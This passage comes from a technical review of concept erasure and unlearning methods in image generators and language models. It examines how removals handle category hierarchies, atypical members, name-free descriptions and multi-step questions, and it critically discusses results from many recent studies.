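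The method's goal also leaves a gap, because it aims to keep the model's old response to "bird", which presumably included some bald eagles. Tu and colleagues score the pictures by how well they fit the word "bird", so a bald eagle would pass. A better test would be to prompt the model for "a bird" several hundred times and count the bald eagles.

### A graph of neighbouring words

Han, Ge and colleagues (2025) address narrower categories in *GrOCE*, noting that erasing "bear" can leave "grizzly" and "polar bear" working as prompts. Their method links words in the text encoder's vocabulary whose embeddings are similar enough, with a stricter threshold where similarities vary more. It follows up to two links from the target, scores every word it reaches and groups the eight highest-scoring words into a cluster. It then deletes any token in a prompt that is too strongly associated with this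 cluster and passes the rest to the generator, whose weights stay the same.

The choice of cluster sets the boundary. When Han and colleagues erased Snoopy without that step, pictures of other characters changed beyond recognition, but with it, those pictures didn't change at all. The second result shows only that the method left the prompts about Mickey Mouse unaltered, since a generator given the same prompt and the same starting noise will draw the same picture.

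Han and colleagues illustrate the method with bears, but their measurements cover cartoon characters, painters' styles and subjects such as violence. They don't report how many of a category's kinds disappear when the category is removed. A limit of eight words can't suit every target. It may be enough for bears, which have eight living species, but there are far more than eight kinds of vehicle, and a rare animal with no kinds would still be grouped with eight other words. Because the links depend on similarity, a graph that links "bear" to "grizzly" is likely to link "grizzly" to "bear" as well, so a request to forget grizzlies could remove every bear.

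### Whose hierarchy?

Any of these methods depends on somebody's decision about what belongs under what, and the studies disagree even about "vehicle".

| Source of the grouping | What it puts under "vehicle" |
|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | bicycle, car, motorcycle, airplane, bus, train, truck, boat |
| Zhu and colleagues, for a ten-label data set | automobile, truck |
| CIFAR-100, first list of vehicles | bicycle, bus, motorcycle, pickup truck, train |
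| CIFAR-100, second list of vehicles | lawn-mower, rocket, streetcar, tank, tractor |

Zhu and colleagues had to group the ten labels of the CIFAR-10 data set themselves, and did so by feature similarity. They put airplanes with birds and ships with horses, so neither airplanes nor ships are in the vehicle group. This grouping is good enough for testing an algorithm, but if someone wanted vehicles removed, using it would leave every ship and airplane in place.

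Automatic grouping has similar problems. Tu and colleagues cluster their targets by CLIP similarity and ask GPT-4o to name the wider category for each cluster. This puts the space shuttle under "airplane", dalmatians under "dog" and killer whales under "mammal", although dogs are also mammals. Xue and colleagues measured the same kind of similarity and found that cats were closer to "dog" than hounds were. Amara and colleagues pair "latte" with "espresso" and "crocodile" with "alligator" in a list meant for narrower and wider concepts, but neither member of either pair is a kind of the other.

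A tree also allows each thing only one parent, while most things belong to several categories. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of someone who is both an actor and a director, and they tried groups that combine gender, occupation and skin colour. *DyME* (2025) uses a hierarchy for copyright that runs from a brand (Disney) through a series to a character (Mickey Mouse), and reports that more characters leak as the request widens. Mickey is under Disney in this hierarchy because the company owns him, but a developer removing mice from a generator would group him with other mice. Hampton's students called a car seat a chair and a chair furniture but wouldn't call the car seat furniture, which suggests that even a carefully built tree will sometimes give answers that people reject.

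WordNet, which Dai and colleagues use, at least lists kinds that people compiled, but it can't show what a particular person meant by a word. Before erasing anything, a developer could show that person WordNet's list of kinds and ask whether "vehicle" includes sledges, lifts and horse-drawn carts.

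## Atypical members and categories with many forms

Robins and penguins are both birds, so a request to remove the concept of birds covers both. A removal that works on robins may fail on penguins, because most procedures start from a word's embedding or a set of examples, and either may represent typical members better than atypical ones. How often this happens depends partly on whether the same members are typical for models as for people.

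### Typicality in language models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic human ratings, including those of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg. They digitized and published ratings for 1,049 items in 34 categories. For each item, they computed the cosine between its embedding and that of its category's name (for example, "robin" and "bird"). They then used a rank correlation to check whether items that people rate as more typical had higher cosines. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

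The correlations were weak. BERT, a model built to represent text rather than generate it, reached 0.38, while most of the models that generate text stayed below 0.15. The same embeddings still sorted the items into roughly the right categories. So they usually place penguins with other birds, but they don't reliably place robins closer than penguins to the word "bird".

This matters for the smallest linear edit, in which each word's share of the change equals its cosine with the target. If the cosines hardly follow typicality, an edit to "bird" could miss "robin" almost as easily as "penguin". Cosines may follow typicality somewhat more closely in image generators. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses a text encoder from the CLIP family, and two encoders from that family did better on this measure than most of the text-generating models.

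A model can also judge typicality better than its embeddings suggest. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT for typicality ratings, which correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64. In their own study of narrower categories, they asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and firs, and gave eight open models the same task. The kind that came to mind most readily for people was the model's top answer in only 8 to 25 per cent of categories, depending on the model. For dogs, people's top five were the labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. One model's top five included three of these, plus the beagle and the Siberian husky.

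The models did better when they only had to compare two kinds. Pedrotti and colleagues measured whether "a glass tumbler is a type of glass" was more predictable to a model than "a shot glass is a type of glass". People had named tumblers more readily than shot glasses. Guessing would pick the more typical kind 50 per cent of the time. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, picked it in 73 per cent of categories for which people produced five kinds or fewer, but in only 61 per cent of those with more than ten.

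### One answer for every tree

When a model is asked to name a member of a category, its answers are much more lopsided than its embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for one-word answers. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees named. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first member American students wrote when psychologists asked them to list several. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'.

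| Answer | Models' answers (%) | People's first answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| oak, as a tree | 95 | 31 |
| orange, as a fruit | 0.4 | 14 |
| tomato, as a vegetable | 0.2 | 11 |
| doctor, as an occupation | 32 | 33 |
| United States, as a country | 0.2 | 66 |

The comparison is rough because the students made their lists around 2004 and were naming as many members as they could. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for oaks.

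Models' most frequent answer for a category often differs from people's. Parikh counted each model's most frequent answer as one vote, and the winning answer matched people's top answer in only 5 of 14 categories. The top answer isn't always the most common word either. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but carrots made up 92 per cent of the vegetables and potatoes appeared 4 times in 828 answers. A developer therefore can't use Rosch's ratings to predict which members a particular model will name, and has to prompt the model to find out.

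### What a prompt with only the category's name can test

Image generators also produce some forms of a category more often than others. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) gave four generators plain prompts, such as "a table in a living room", and prompts that added a detail, such as "a glass table". The plain prompts mostly produced passenger planes, wooden tables and perched birds, though some of the same generators could draw military planes, glass tables and flying birds when prompted for them. The two larger generators drew less varied pictures for plain prompts than the two smaller ones, but followed detailed prompts better.

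Someone who tests a removal by typing "a bird" therefore sees mostly typical birds. The census gives an idea of how much this could hide. Suppose a removal has no effect on oranges, and the model goes on volunteering them at the old rate of 3 in 828. If the answers are independent, a tester who asks for a fruit 100 times will see no orange with a probability of

(1 − 3/828)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

It would take about 825 prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

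Most procedures change the response to the category word itself, so "a fruit" could produce an empty bowl while "an orange" still produces an orange. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", prompts for cars still worked almost as before. A test that used only the word "vehicle" would have checked just the prompt that the procedure was designed to change. If a procedure instead removed only the typical members, a tester would notice straight away. A model that lost only apples, for example, would have to name some other fruit, probably a mango, since mangoes make up 77 per cent of the models' answers other than "apple".

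Asking for atypical members in general terms doesn't help much. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for "an unusual fruit", 44 per cent of the answers were durian and 34 per cent were rambutan. The tester needs a list of members to try by name, and a list written from memory may be too short. Pedrotti and colleagues' Italian speakers produced 5 kinds of orchid, while Llama 3.1 70B produced 26 real ones. A model's list needs checking, though, because about 18 per cent of the kinds that Llama named across all categories, including a "red California fir", never occurred in a large collection of Italian text.

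Even a complete list of specific prompts can miss some forms of a category. Teotia and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had trouble drawing birds with closed wings on request, although it drew them for plain prompts. A thorough test would use both specific and plain prompts and group the surviving pictures by kind.

### The many forms of violence

A tester can look up the names of birds, but there is no such list for violence, which takes forms as visually different as a riot and a stabbing. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) reports that erasure often succeeded for proper nouns whatever the method, but was sometimes difficult for common nouns such as "cat" and "dog". One possible reason is that cats vary more than a single cartoon character does.

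In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods fail on broad concepts because they represent each concept by a single signal. In their example pictures, two earlier methods, SAFREE and TRCE, suppress bloodshed but leave gunfights and riots.

There is some evidence that forgetting can spread across very different forms. *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026) describes an image classifier that was made to forget tigers in sketches and then failed to recognize them in photographs, clip art and paintings. The forgetting also spread to similar-looking classes, much like Zhu and colleagues' representation gravity. The result may not carry over to image generators, because a classifier learns to give every tiger the same label, whatever the style of the image.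 An image generator has had no comparable training to treat a riot and a stabbing as the same thing.

Cai and colleagues' method represents a broad concept by 16 signals. It works in five steps:

1. It assembles 400 prompts that involve violence and pairs each with a prompt that leaves out the violence but keeps everything else. The generator draws four pictures for each prompt, using the same starting noise for both members of a pair.
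2. CLIP's image encoder turns every picture into an embedding. Within each pair, the method subtracts each non-violent embedding from each violent one, which gives 16 differences per pair and 6,400 in all. Subtraction cancels much of what the pictures share, such as the street or the weather.
3. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the differences into 16 groups so that each lies closest to the average of its own group. Cai and colleagues call these averages "prototypes".
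4. The generator takes text rather than picture embeddings, so the method learns a substitute prompt for each prototype. It adjusts a string of artificial token embeddings 2,000 times, until CLIP's text encoder turns them into something that points in nearly the same direction as the prototype. Nobody could type the result, but the generator can use it as a prompt.
5. When a user enters a prompt, the method finds the learned prompt with the highest cosine to it. If this cosine is below a threshold, the generator runs normally. Otherwise the method steers the picture away from that learned prompt.

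In the last step, the generator replaces its usual noise prediction with

ε(x) + α [ε(x, c) − ε(x)] − β [ε(x, p) − ε(x)]

where x is the half-finished picture, c is the user's prompt, p is the learned prompt, and α and β set the strengths. The first two terms are ordinary guidance toward the user's prompt. The third has the reversed sign that ESD uses, but ESD trains the reversal into the weights, while this method applies it to each picture as the generator draws it. The weights stay the same, so anyone who has a copy of them can leave this step out.

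Cai and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 4,703 prompts from a standard set that tends to produce harmful images. They pooled the prototypes for seven harmful concepts. The table gives the percentage of images that an automatic detector flagged as inappropriate.

| Type of prompt | Before removal | ESD | TRCE | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hate | 21.2 | 3.5 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
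| harassment | 19.7 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| illegal activity | 19.4 | 16.7 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| self-harm | 35.5 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| sexual | 54.5 | 16.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| shocking | 42.1 | 16.1 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| violence | 40.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| all | 35.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The method cut the overall rate from 35.6 to 5.2 per cent, but TRCE, the best earlier method, had already reached 5.7. If each prompt produced one picture, the gap between the two methods is about 24 pictures. For violence, the three methods score within half a point of one another. A method that generally missed gunfights and riots should have scored worse, unless few of the prompts ask for such scenes or the detector overlooks them. The scores don't separate the forms of violence, so only a few example pictures support the claim that earlier methods miss some of them.

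Cai and colleagues have better evidence that one signal is not enough. They varied the number of prototypes for sexual content from 1 to 128, and a nudity detector detected steadily less nudity as the number rose from 1 to 16. The pictures also matched their prompts less well at 16, though the match largely recovered with more prototypes. For narrow targets they used far fewer prototypes, one for a painter's style and two for a cartoon character.

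To see what the prototypes had captured, Cai and colleagues looked for the words in CLIP's vocabulary closest to each. One prototype for violence is close to "bloody" and "gore", and two others are close to "riots". Other prototypes are close to "policeman", to "stadiums" and "cheerleader", and to "bartender" and "waitress". Of the 16 prototypes for illegal activity, 5 concern graffiti and murals. Cai and colleagues suggest that web captions often associate graffiti with vandalism.

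These prototypes could cause over-removal. A prompt for a waitress in a quiet bar may be close enough to a violence prototype to trigger the steering, and a prompt for a city-commissioned mural may be close to a prototype for illegal activity. For these broad targets, Cai and colleagues measured general image quality but not whether the model can still generate such harmless scenes. Amara and colleagues' rule that a model should lose "fight" but keep boxing would be a hard test for this method, because one of its violence prototypes is close to the name of another combat sport, Muay Thai.

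### One prototype or sixteen

Cai and colleagues use several prototypes for a category, whereas in Rosch's theory a single summary represents the whole category. In the earlier example of horses' heights, no cut-off around the average of all four horses could include the miniature horse and exclude the donkeys, which are 100 to 120 cm tall. If the three ordinary horses and the miniature one are treated as separate groups, their averages are 160 and 80 cm. A cut-off of 10 cm around each average then includes all four horses and the new miniature horse of 78 cm, but excludes the donkeys.

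Several averages therefore behave more like remembered examples than like one prototype, and the resemblance grows with the number of groups. With one group, the method has a single prototype, and with as many groups as examples, it stores every example separately. A form of violence missing from the prompts supplies no differences, and a rare form can still disappear into an average at 16 groups. If the rare form occurs in only one of the 400 pairs of prompts, it supplies 16 of the 6,400 differences, and k-means will probably merge it with something more common.

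Cai and colleagues' method also differs from exemplar theory in its final step, where it uses only the nearest prototype instead of adding up an item's similarity to every remembered example. So if a user asks for a bloody riot, the generator steers away from either the blood or the riot, but not both.

### Setting removal against typicality ratings

Nobody seems to have compared how well a removal works on each member of a category with how typical people consider that member. The closest result is Saha and colleagues' finding that less similar variants survive removal more often. But they measured similarity inside a model, and Shani and colleagues found that such similarity correlates only weakly with human typicality judgments.

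The experiment would take fairly little work, because the ratings are now public. A researcher could take 50 birds from the lists and have a generator draw each one 20 times by name, before and after removing "bird". Each bird's score would be the proportion of its recognizable pictures that disappeared, leaving out any bird that the original generator couldn't draw. The researcher would then correlate these scores with the typicality ratings. With 50 birds, a correlation stronger than about 0.28 in either direction would arise by chance only one time in twenty. The researcher would also need to check the lists for animals that aren't birds. One of Rosch's lists includes the bat, and it would not be a leak if the generator could still draw bats after the removal.

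The experiment needs a procedure that removes at least some birds. If nearly every bird survived, as the vehicles did with Saha and colleagues' six methods, there would be no differences for typicality to explain. A better choice would be to train on a forget set of pictures the generator produces for "a bird", which would be mostly of typical birds. In a second version, the forget set would contain equal numbers of pictures of 25 birds, both typical and atypical, and the researcher would test the other 25. If atypical birds survived more often in the first version but not in the second, the skewed examples would be the cause, and developers could fix the problem by choosing more varied ones.

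Other differences between birds could produce the same pattern. Typical birds may appear in more captions, and some names, such as "hummingbird", contain the target word. The analysis would have to control for both, and for each name's cosine similarity to "bird". If cosine similarity predicted survival and typicality added nothing, removal would follow the model's similarities rather than those people perceive. If neither predicted survival, removal would affect all birds alike, as it should if the concept of a bird is a definition.

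People should judge the pictures, because automatic judges favour typical members of a category. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested judges on pairs of pictures. In one pair, the prompt described an animal beside a pond and specified a single small branch behind it. The correct picture got the branch right and showed an unusual animal, a cockroach, while the other showed a cat and got the branch wrong. On the animal pairs, a widely used score based on CLIP ranked the correct picture higher only 25 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 56 per cent of the time. Most of the human judges chose the correct picture in 91 per cent of pairs. The study didn't test removal, but a judge with this bias might fail to count a surviving penguin as a bird, which would make the removal look more complete than it was.

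## Descriptions that never use the name

In the party game Taboo, a player has to get a partner to say the word on a card without using that word or five related words printed below it. In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of "baseball", with "sport", "bat", "hit", "pitch" and "base" also banned. A player can still describe people who strike a thrown ball with a long wooden cylinder and then run between four safe positions. Yudkowsky recommends the same exercise for settling disputes, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. With the word "sound" banned, one person says that the tree makes the air vibrate, the other says that nobody has an experience of hearing, and neither denies the other's claim.

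The exercise works because people can express an idea without using its name or the words most closely associated with it. If a removal changes only how a model responds to certain words, users can still reach the target by describing it. A tester who tries every breed of horse by name won't discover this, because none of those prompts is a description.

Prompts can lead to a target without its name in different ways:

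| Route to the target | Example for "horse" | What the answer should keep |
|---|---|---|
| unique description | the animal that pulls a hansom cab | the cab |
| associated context | a jockey at the racetrack | the jockey and the racetrack |
| chain of inferences | the animal in the name of a unit of engine power | the unit |

A unique description applies only, or almost only, to the target. An associated context makes the target likely to appear without referring to it. A chain of inferences needs an intermediate answer, such as "horsepower", before the final one. In all three cases, an answer that mentions a horse is a leak, but blocking the whole prompt would be over-removal.

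### Linking two facts about an unnamed person

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests unique descriptions with multiple-choice questions. Each question gives one fact about "the subject" and asks which of several other facts is also true of the subject. For example, a model that connects the Hyperloop, a proposed transport system, with Elon Musk can then choose Neuralink, one of his companies. The questions cover technology, tennis players and actors. The wrong options are facts about people of the same gender and roughly the same generation, so a model can't rule them out by pronouns or dates.

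Even an unaltered model can find questions harder when they describe a person without giving the name. Maharjan and Liu compared answers to questions with and without names. On questions about little-known actors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 78 per cent correctly with the name and 62 per cent without it, while GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 20.6 points without the name. They conclude that language models depend on names to retrieve facts, but their results support this much better for little-known people than for famous ones. Claude answered 98.5 per cent of questions about famous actors correctly without the name, so the name could have added at most 1.5 points. A fair test of removal therefore has to compare the altered model's name-free answers with the original model's.

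Maharjan and Liu then used 300 questions and answers about Musk to try to make Qwen3-8B, an open language model, forget him. They tested it on association questions that the original model had answered correctly by naming Musk in its written reasoning, so the original model's scores are 100 per cent by construction.

| Method | Overlap with right answers to direct questions (0 to 1) | Association questions about Musk answered correctly (%) | Reasoning that named Musk (%) | Association questions about others answered correctly (%) |
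|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.311 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| gradient ascent | 0.272 | 58.4 | 93.5 | 76.8 |
| gradient ascent plus training on a retain set | 0.282 | 68.8 | 89.6 | 73.7 |
| negative preference optimization | 0.112 | 64.9 | 92.2 | 75.8 |

Negative preference optimization gives the clearest evidence of a gap between direct and indirect questions. The model's direct answers lost almost two thirds of their overlap with the right ones, but it still named Musk in its reasoning on 92 per cent of the association questions. The other two methods hardly reduced this overlap, although they made the right answers much less probable. Their results are weaker evidence because the model may still have been answering direct questions.

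Scores on questions about other people also fell, by more than half as much as the scores for Musk, so much of the loss was general damage. This was clearer in Llama 3. After gradient ascent, Musk's name never appeared in its reasoning, but it also got more than half of the questions about other people wrong.

The results for other targets depended on how famous they were. After negative preference optimization, the models named popular targets in their reasoning in more than 74 per cent of cases. They never named little-known targets there, but still answered 60 to 90 per cent of the questions about them. Maharjan and Liu think that these models link one fact directly to another without identifying the person. If so, a check for the name alone would miss the leak, and someone who already knew one fact about a private person could use the model to learn another.

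To test whether naming the person helps a model answer, they took 50 questions that Qwen3 had answered correctly and told the model not to mention the subject's name while reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100 to 63 per cent, which they take as evidence that the model uses the name to connect the two facts. But the instruction may also have disrupted the reasoning in other ways, and repeating questions chosen for their correct answers will usually produce some errors even without a ban. A better control would ban an irrelevant word from the reasoning. The model still answered most of the questions correctly under the ban, so it often managed without writing the name.

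### Aliases, descriptions and blanked-out names

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, removed well-known people from Llama 3.1 and then asked about them without their usual names. Each prompt used an alias, a description, a clue about the person's relation to something else, or a blank where the name would be. The table shows the percentage of prompts that still recovered information about the person.

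| Type of prompt | Before removal | OPT-OUT | SimNPO | ReGLU | LUNAR | ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias | 88.9 | 73.9 | 87.9 | 93.9 | 69.7 | 22.5 |
| description | 69.7 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 71.2 | 21.3 |
| relation clue | 79.0 | 55.1 | 90.9 | 72.7 | 68.7 | 15.5 |
| blanked-out name | 40.0 | 45.5 | 38.2 | 63.6 | 49.1 | 21.7 |

Three of the four earlier methods had already failed with ordinary prompts, since the target's name still appeared in 50 to 73 per cent of their answers. We can therefore learn little from their results here about descriptions in particular. ReGLU's results are more informative because the name appeared in only 1.5 per cent of its answers to ordinary prompts. Descriptions still recovered information 81.8 per cent of the time.

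In half of the comparisons between an earlier method and the original model, recovery was higher after removal than before. Removal is unlikely to teach a model anything about the person, so the scores must be noisy or reflect something besides knowledge. The percentages also imply that the models didn't all answer the same number of prompts. So differences of about ten points in this table don't mean much.

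ERUF, Mahmood and colleagues' method, did far better. It compares the model's average activations on prompts about the target with those on prompts about other people, and treats the difference as the target's direction. It weakens that direction wherever it is unusually strong, then trains a small addition to the weights to reproduce the effect. An alias or a description can activate the same direction as the name, which would explain why the method also works on them. About a fifth of the descriptions still worked, however, and the method also suppressed information about related musicians that the model was supposed to keep.

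### Direct, reverse and indirect questions

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, test removing particular facts instead of everything about a person. Their four topics are the 1986 breakup of the space shuttle Challenger, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They use 25 facts per topic and ask about each fact in three ways.

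| Type | Example | Does the question use the name? |
|---|---|---|
| direct | how long after lift-off the Challenger broke apart | yes |
| reverse | which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off | no, the name is the answer |
| indirect | how far into its flight the disaster of January 1986 happened | no |

They write 15 versions of every question and count a fact as forgotten only if no version reveals it. The next table gives the percentage of facts about the Challenger disaster that Llama 3.2 still revealed. The first three columns of results come from training on direct questions alone. The other three come from a training set that also contained reverse questions and a more carefully chosen retain set. Neither training set contained indirect questions.

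| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Direct, richer training | Direct or indirect, richer training | Reverse, richer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| gradient ascent plus retain set | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| negative preference optimization | 16 | 28 | 92 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 12 | 20 | 24 |
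| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 8 | 68 | 96 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After training on direct questions alone, the model usually revealed more when asked reverse questions than indirect ones. With negative preference optimization, it still supplied the name for 92 per cent of the facts in response to reverse questions. This is expected because the training suppressed "73" as an answer, while a reverse question contains "73" and asks for the name, which the training never suppressed.

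RMU, which pushes the model's activations on forget-set text in a random direction, shows the widest gap. Direct questions recovered only one of the 25 facts, but adding indirect questions raised the total to 20. Peleg and colleagues found that RMU took effect on every capitalized "Challenger" but not on "challenger". Here the removal seems to have targeted a word, so a question that omits the name would leave most of the model's knowledge accessible.

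A response tied to a word also causes over-removal. For example, the model should still be able to give the depth of Challenger Deep, a part of the ocean floor, and the first letter to appear twice in the word "Challenger". After training on direct questions alone, every method except JensUn++ got the letter question wrong or produced gibberish. Like questions about seahorses when the target is "horse", these questions share letters with the target but concern something else.

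### Training on varied questions

These failures may have occurred because the training was too narrow, and the right-hand columns of the table support this explanation. Adding reverse questions and the better retain set reduced the reverse score for negative preference optimization from 92 to zero. It also reduced leaks through indirect questions for most methods, even though the training contained no indirect questions. Both changes were made together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

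Richer training hardly helped RMU, and the model still gave 96 per cent of the facts in answer to reverse questions. A method that responds to the surface features of a text may only learn to respond to more of those features.

Peleg and colleagues revised JensUn, the refusal method that Singh and colleagues tested on paraphrases. Their version, JensUn++, also trains the model to stop partway through the old answer and refuse, which helps if an unfamiliar question gets the answer started. They removed all four topics from Llama 3.2, one after another. With JensUn++, the model then revealed 3 per cent of the facts under any of the three types of question, compared with 14 to 38 per cent with the four other methods they compared. JensUn++ also replaced most of JensUn's gibberish with readable refusals.

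The facts closest to the target are still hard to keep. Removing the Challenger disaster from a model should not stop it from answering when the shuttle first flew. When training used only direct questions, four of the six methods, including JensUn++, reduced accuracy on such facts from 44 per cent to zero. With richer training and all four topics removed, accuracy on the closest facts was 38.7 per cent for JensUn++ and between 17.3 and 30.7 per cent for the other methods. Training on more varied questions helps a developer cover indirect questions, but the developer also needs examples of facts just outside the target.

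### Chains of inference

A question may also require the model to combine two or more facts, such as who directed a film and which country that director is from. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, built such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They trained Llama 3 to forget facts using only direct questions, then tested it with other wordings, inverse questions and chains of two or three steps.

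After negative preference optimization, the measured share of facts forgotten was 63.5 per cent for direct questions, 59.5 per cent for other wordings, 40.6 per cent for chains and only 20.9 per cent for inverse questions. Before removal, all four figures were between 7 and 12 per cent because the model already made some mistakes. The inverse result agrees with Peleg and colleagues' finding that reverse questions reveal a great deal.

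Dahal and colleagues also propose a method that combines negative preference optimization with ordinary training on ten neighbouring facts. It reached 100 per cent forgetting on direct questions, other wordings and chains, but only 72.5 per cent on inverse questions. Accuracy on unrelated facts about the same subjects fell from 72.8 to 69.8 per cent. The neighbouring facts are included to preserve knowledge, so they can't fully explain the better forgetting.

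Chains don't always reveal more than direct questions. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, compared direct questions with six forms of inference. They measure forgetting as

1 − (accuracy after removal / accuracy before removal)

so 100 per cent means that the model no longer answers any question correctly. The table shows three methods on Llama 3.1.

| Form of question | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimization | RMU |
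|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 72.0 | 71.9 | 22.0 |
| chain of two facts | 82.8 | 60.6 | 33.0 |
| another name for the subject | 69.1 | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| elimination of the alternatives | 33.3 | 31.4 | 81.3 |
| backward from a false consequence | 88.6 | 26.8 | 10.6 |

Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on chains more than on direct questions, while negative preference optimization did the reverse. Across the 18 combinations of six methods and three models, measured forgetting was lower for two-fact chains than for direct questions in 10, about what one would expect if the form of the question made no consistent difference. It was also lower for elimination questions in 12 cases and for questions using another name in 11, so testing only the usual name would miss some leaks here too.

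Low accuracy on a chain doesn't necessarily mean that the model has forgotten the fact, because a damaged model may know both links and fail to combine them. High accuracy is ambiguous too. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, the fact to forget is that a man called Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. The question asks on which continent he held citizenship, using his name but not mentioning France. A model could answer "Europe" without remembering that fact, because the name sounds French or because it remembers something else about him.

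A developer also has to decide which consequences of a fact to remove along with it. In this example, "Europe" reveals less than "France", and a person who wanted his nationality forgotten might not mind if the model could still give his continent. If he did mind, the developer would have to remove everything that would let the model work out the continent, perhaps including his birthplace and his parents. The developer could instead remove the fact that France is in Europe, but that would make the model useless for many other purposes.

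### How often training text leaves out the name

Models learn to respond to descriptions partly because people use them in place of names. An article about a football team names it once or twice, then calls it "the team" or "they". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tried to mark every mention of a person, place or thing in English Wikipedia, including those that don't use its name. For Buffalo, New York, they found "the Queen City", "this city", "his hometown" and "a town on the banks of Lake Erie".

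The roughly 400 million marked mentions came from three overlapping sources. Links between articles supplied 115 million, a program that matches names to database entries supplied 203 million, and a program that works out which words in a text refer to the same thing supplied 310 million. The first two sources together cover at most 318 million mentions, so the third must have found at least 82 million that the others missed, or about a fifth of the total. Some of these use a shortened name, such as "Allen" for the quarterback Josh Allen, and there are other nameless mentions outside this group, so a fifth is only a rough guide to how often writers leave out the name.

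A developer who builds a forget set by searching for sentences that contain "Buffalo Bills" will miss those that only say "the team". Searching for whole articles that contain the name finds more of them, because the third program could connect "the team" with the Bills only if the same stretch of text also identified them more directly. For the same reason, these figures can't measure how often a text describes something without identifying it anywhere.

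A longer list of names is not a good substitute. When Gottesman and colleagues searched for an entity's main name with correct capitalisation, 84 per cent of the passages retrieved for the most frequently mentioned entities were about them. When they added aliases and ignored capitals, the figure fell to 27 per cent, since "Buffalo" alone may be a city, a team or an animal. With their own marked mentions, at least 97 per cent of the passages were relevant. A forget set built from the longer list would contain mostly irrelevant text, and training on it could remove too much.

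They also trained a small language model on the marked text and compared the facts it got right with those it got wrong. When the two things in a fact appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, the text had named both explicitly more often for the facts the model got right. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with Maharjan and Liu's evidence that names help models retrieve facts. Names can matter a great deal in learning even if they are not the only way to reach what a model has learned.

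### Characters without their names

A few ordinary words can lead an image generator to draw a character that the prompt never names. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts* (2024), He, Huang and colleagues tested whether generators would draw copyrighted characters when the prompt left out their names. The words "videogame" and "plumber" were enough to produce Nintendo's Mario consistently. Each word is harmless alone, but few other plumbers are famous from video games, so the two together come close to a unique description.

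The study also tested services that rewrite a user's prompt to remove a character's name before it reaches the generator. Rewriting alone was not enough to keep the character out, but it worked better when combined with a list of things for the generator to avoid. The generators had not undergone concept erasure, so the results show how strongly unaltered models connect descriptions with characters. A user who describes a videogame plumber in two words may want an original character, and a good removal would supply one that still fits the description.

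Later studies have tested models after erasure, with mixed results. In Xue and colleagues' tests, descriptions of celebrities seldom produced the right person even before removal, so they are weak evidence of what removal achieved. Prompts that imply a concept through context can work better. Wang and colleagues' prompts about jockeys still produced horses after erasure with ESD.

### Erasure guided by images

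A description and a name can lead to similar pictures even if their embeddings are far apart. Some researchers therefore use pictures as well as words to specify the target. TICoE, the method in *Beyond Text Prompts*, starts with a language model that writes varied phrases for the target, such as "gothic church" and "ancient stone church". At each training step, the method takes a random weighted average of the phrases' embeddings,

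w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The average therefore stays inside the region that the phrases span, which is convex in Gärdenfors's sense, apart from a little random noise that the method can add. The method combines this average with a generated picture of a church and trains the model with ESD's reversed guidance.

Removing a concept from an image generator can also remove things that look like it. After erasing "gun", the researchers checked whether the generator could still draw objects of a similar shape or from similar settings. The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed.

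| Method | Phone | Camera | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.0 | 92.5 | 96.3 |
| ESD (words only) | 79.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 |
| Co-Erasing (words and pictures) | 53.1 | 39.7 | 55.6 |
| TICoE (words and pictures) | 95.9 | 92.1 | 96.3 |

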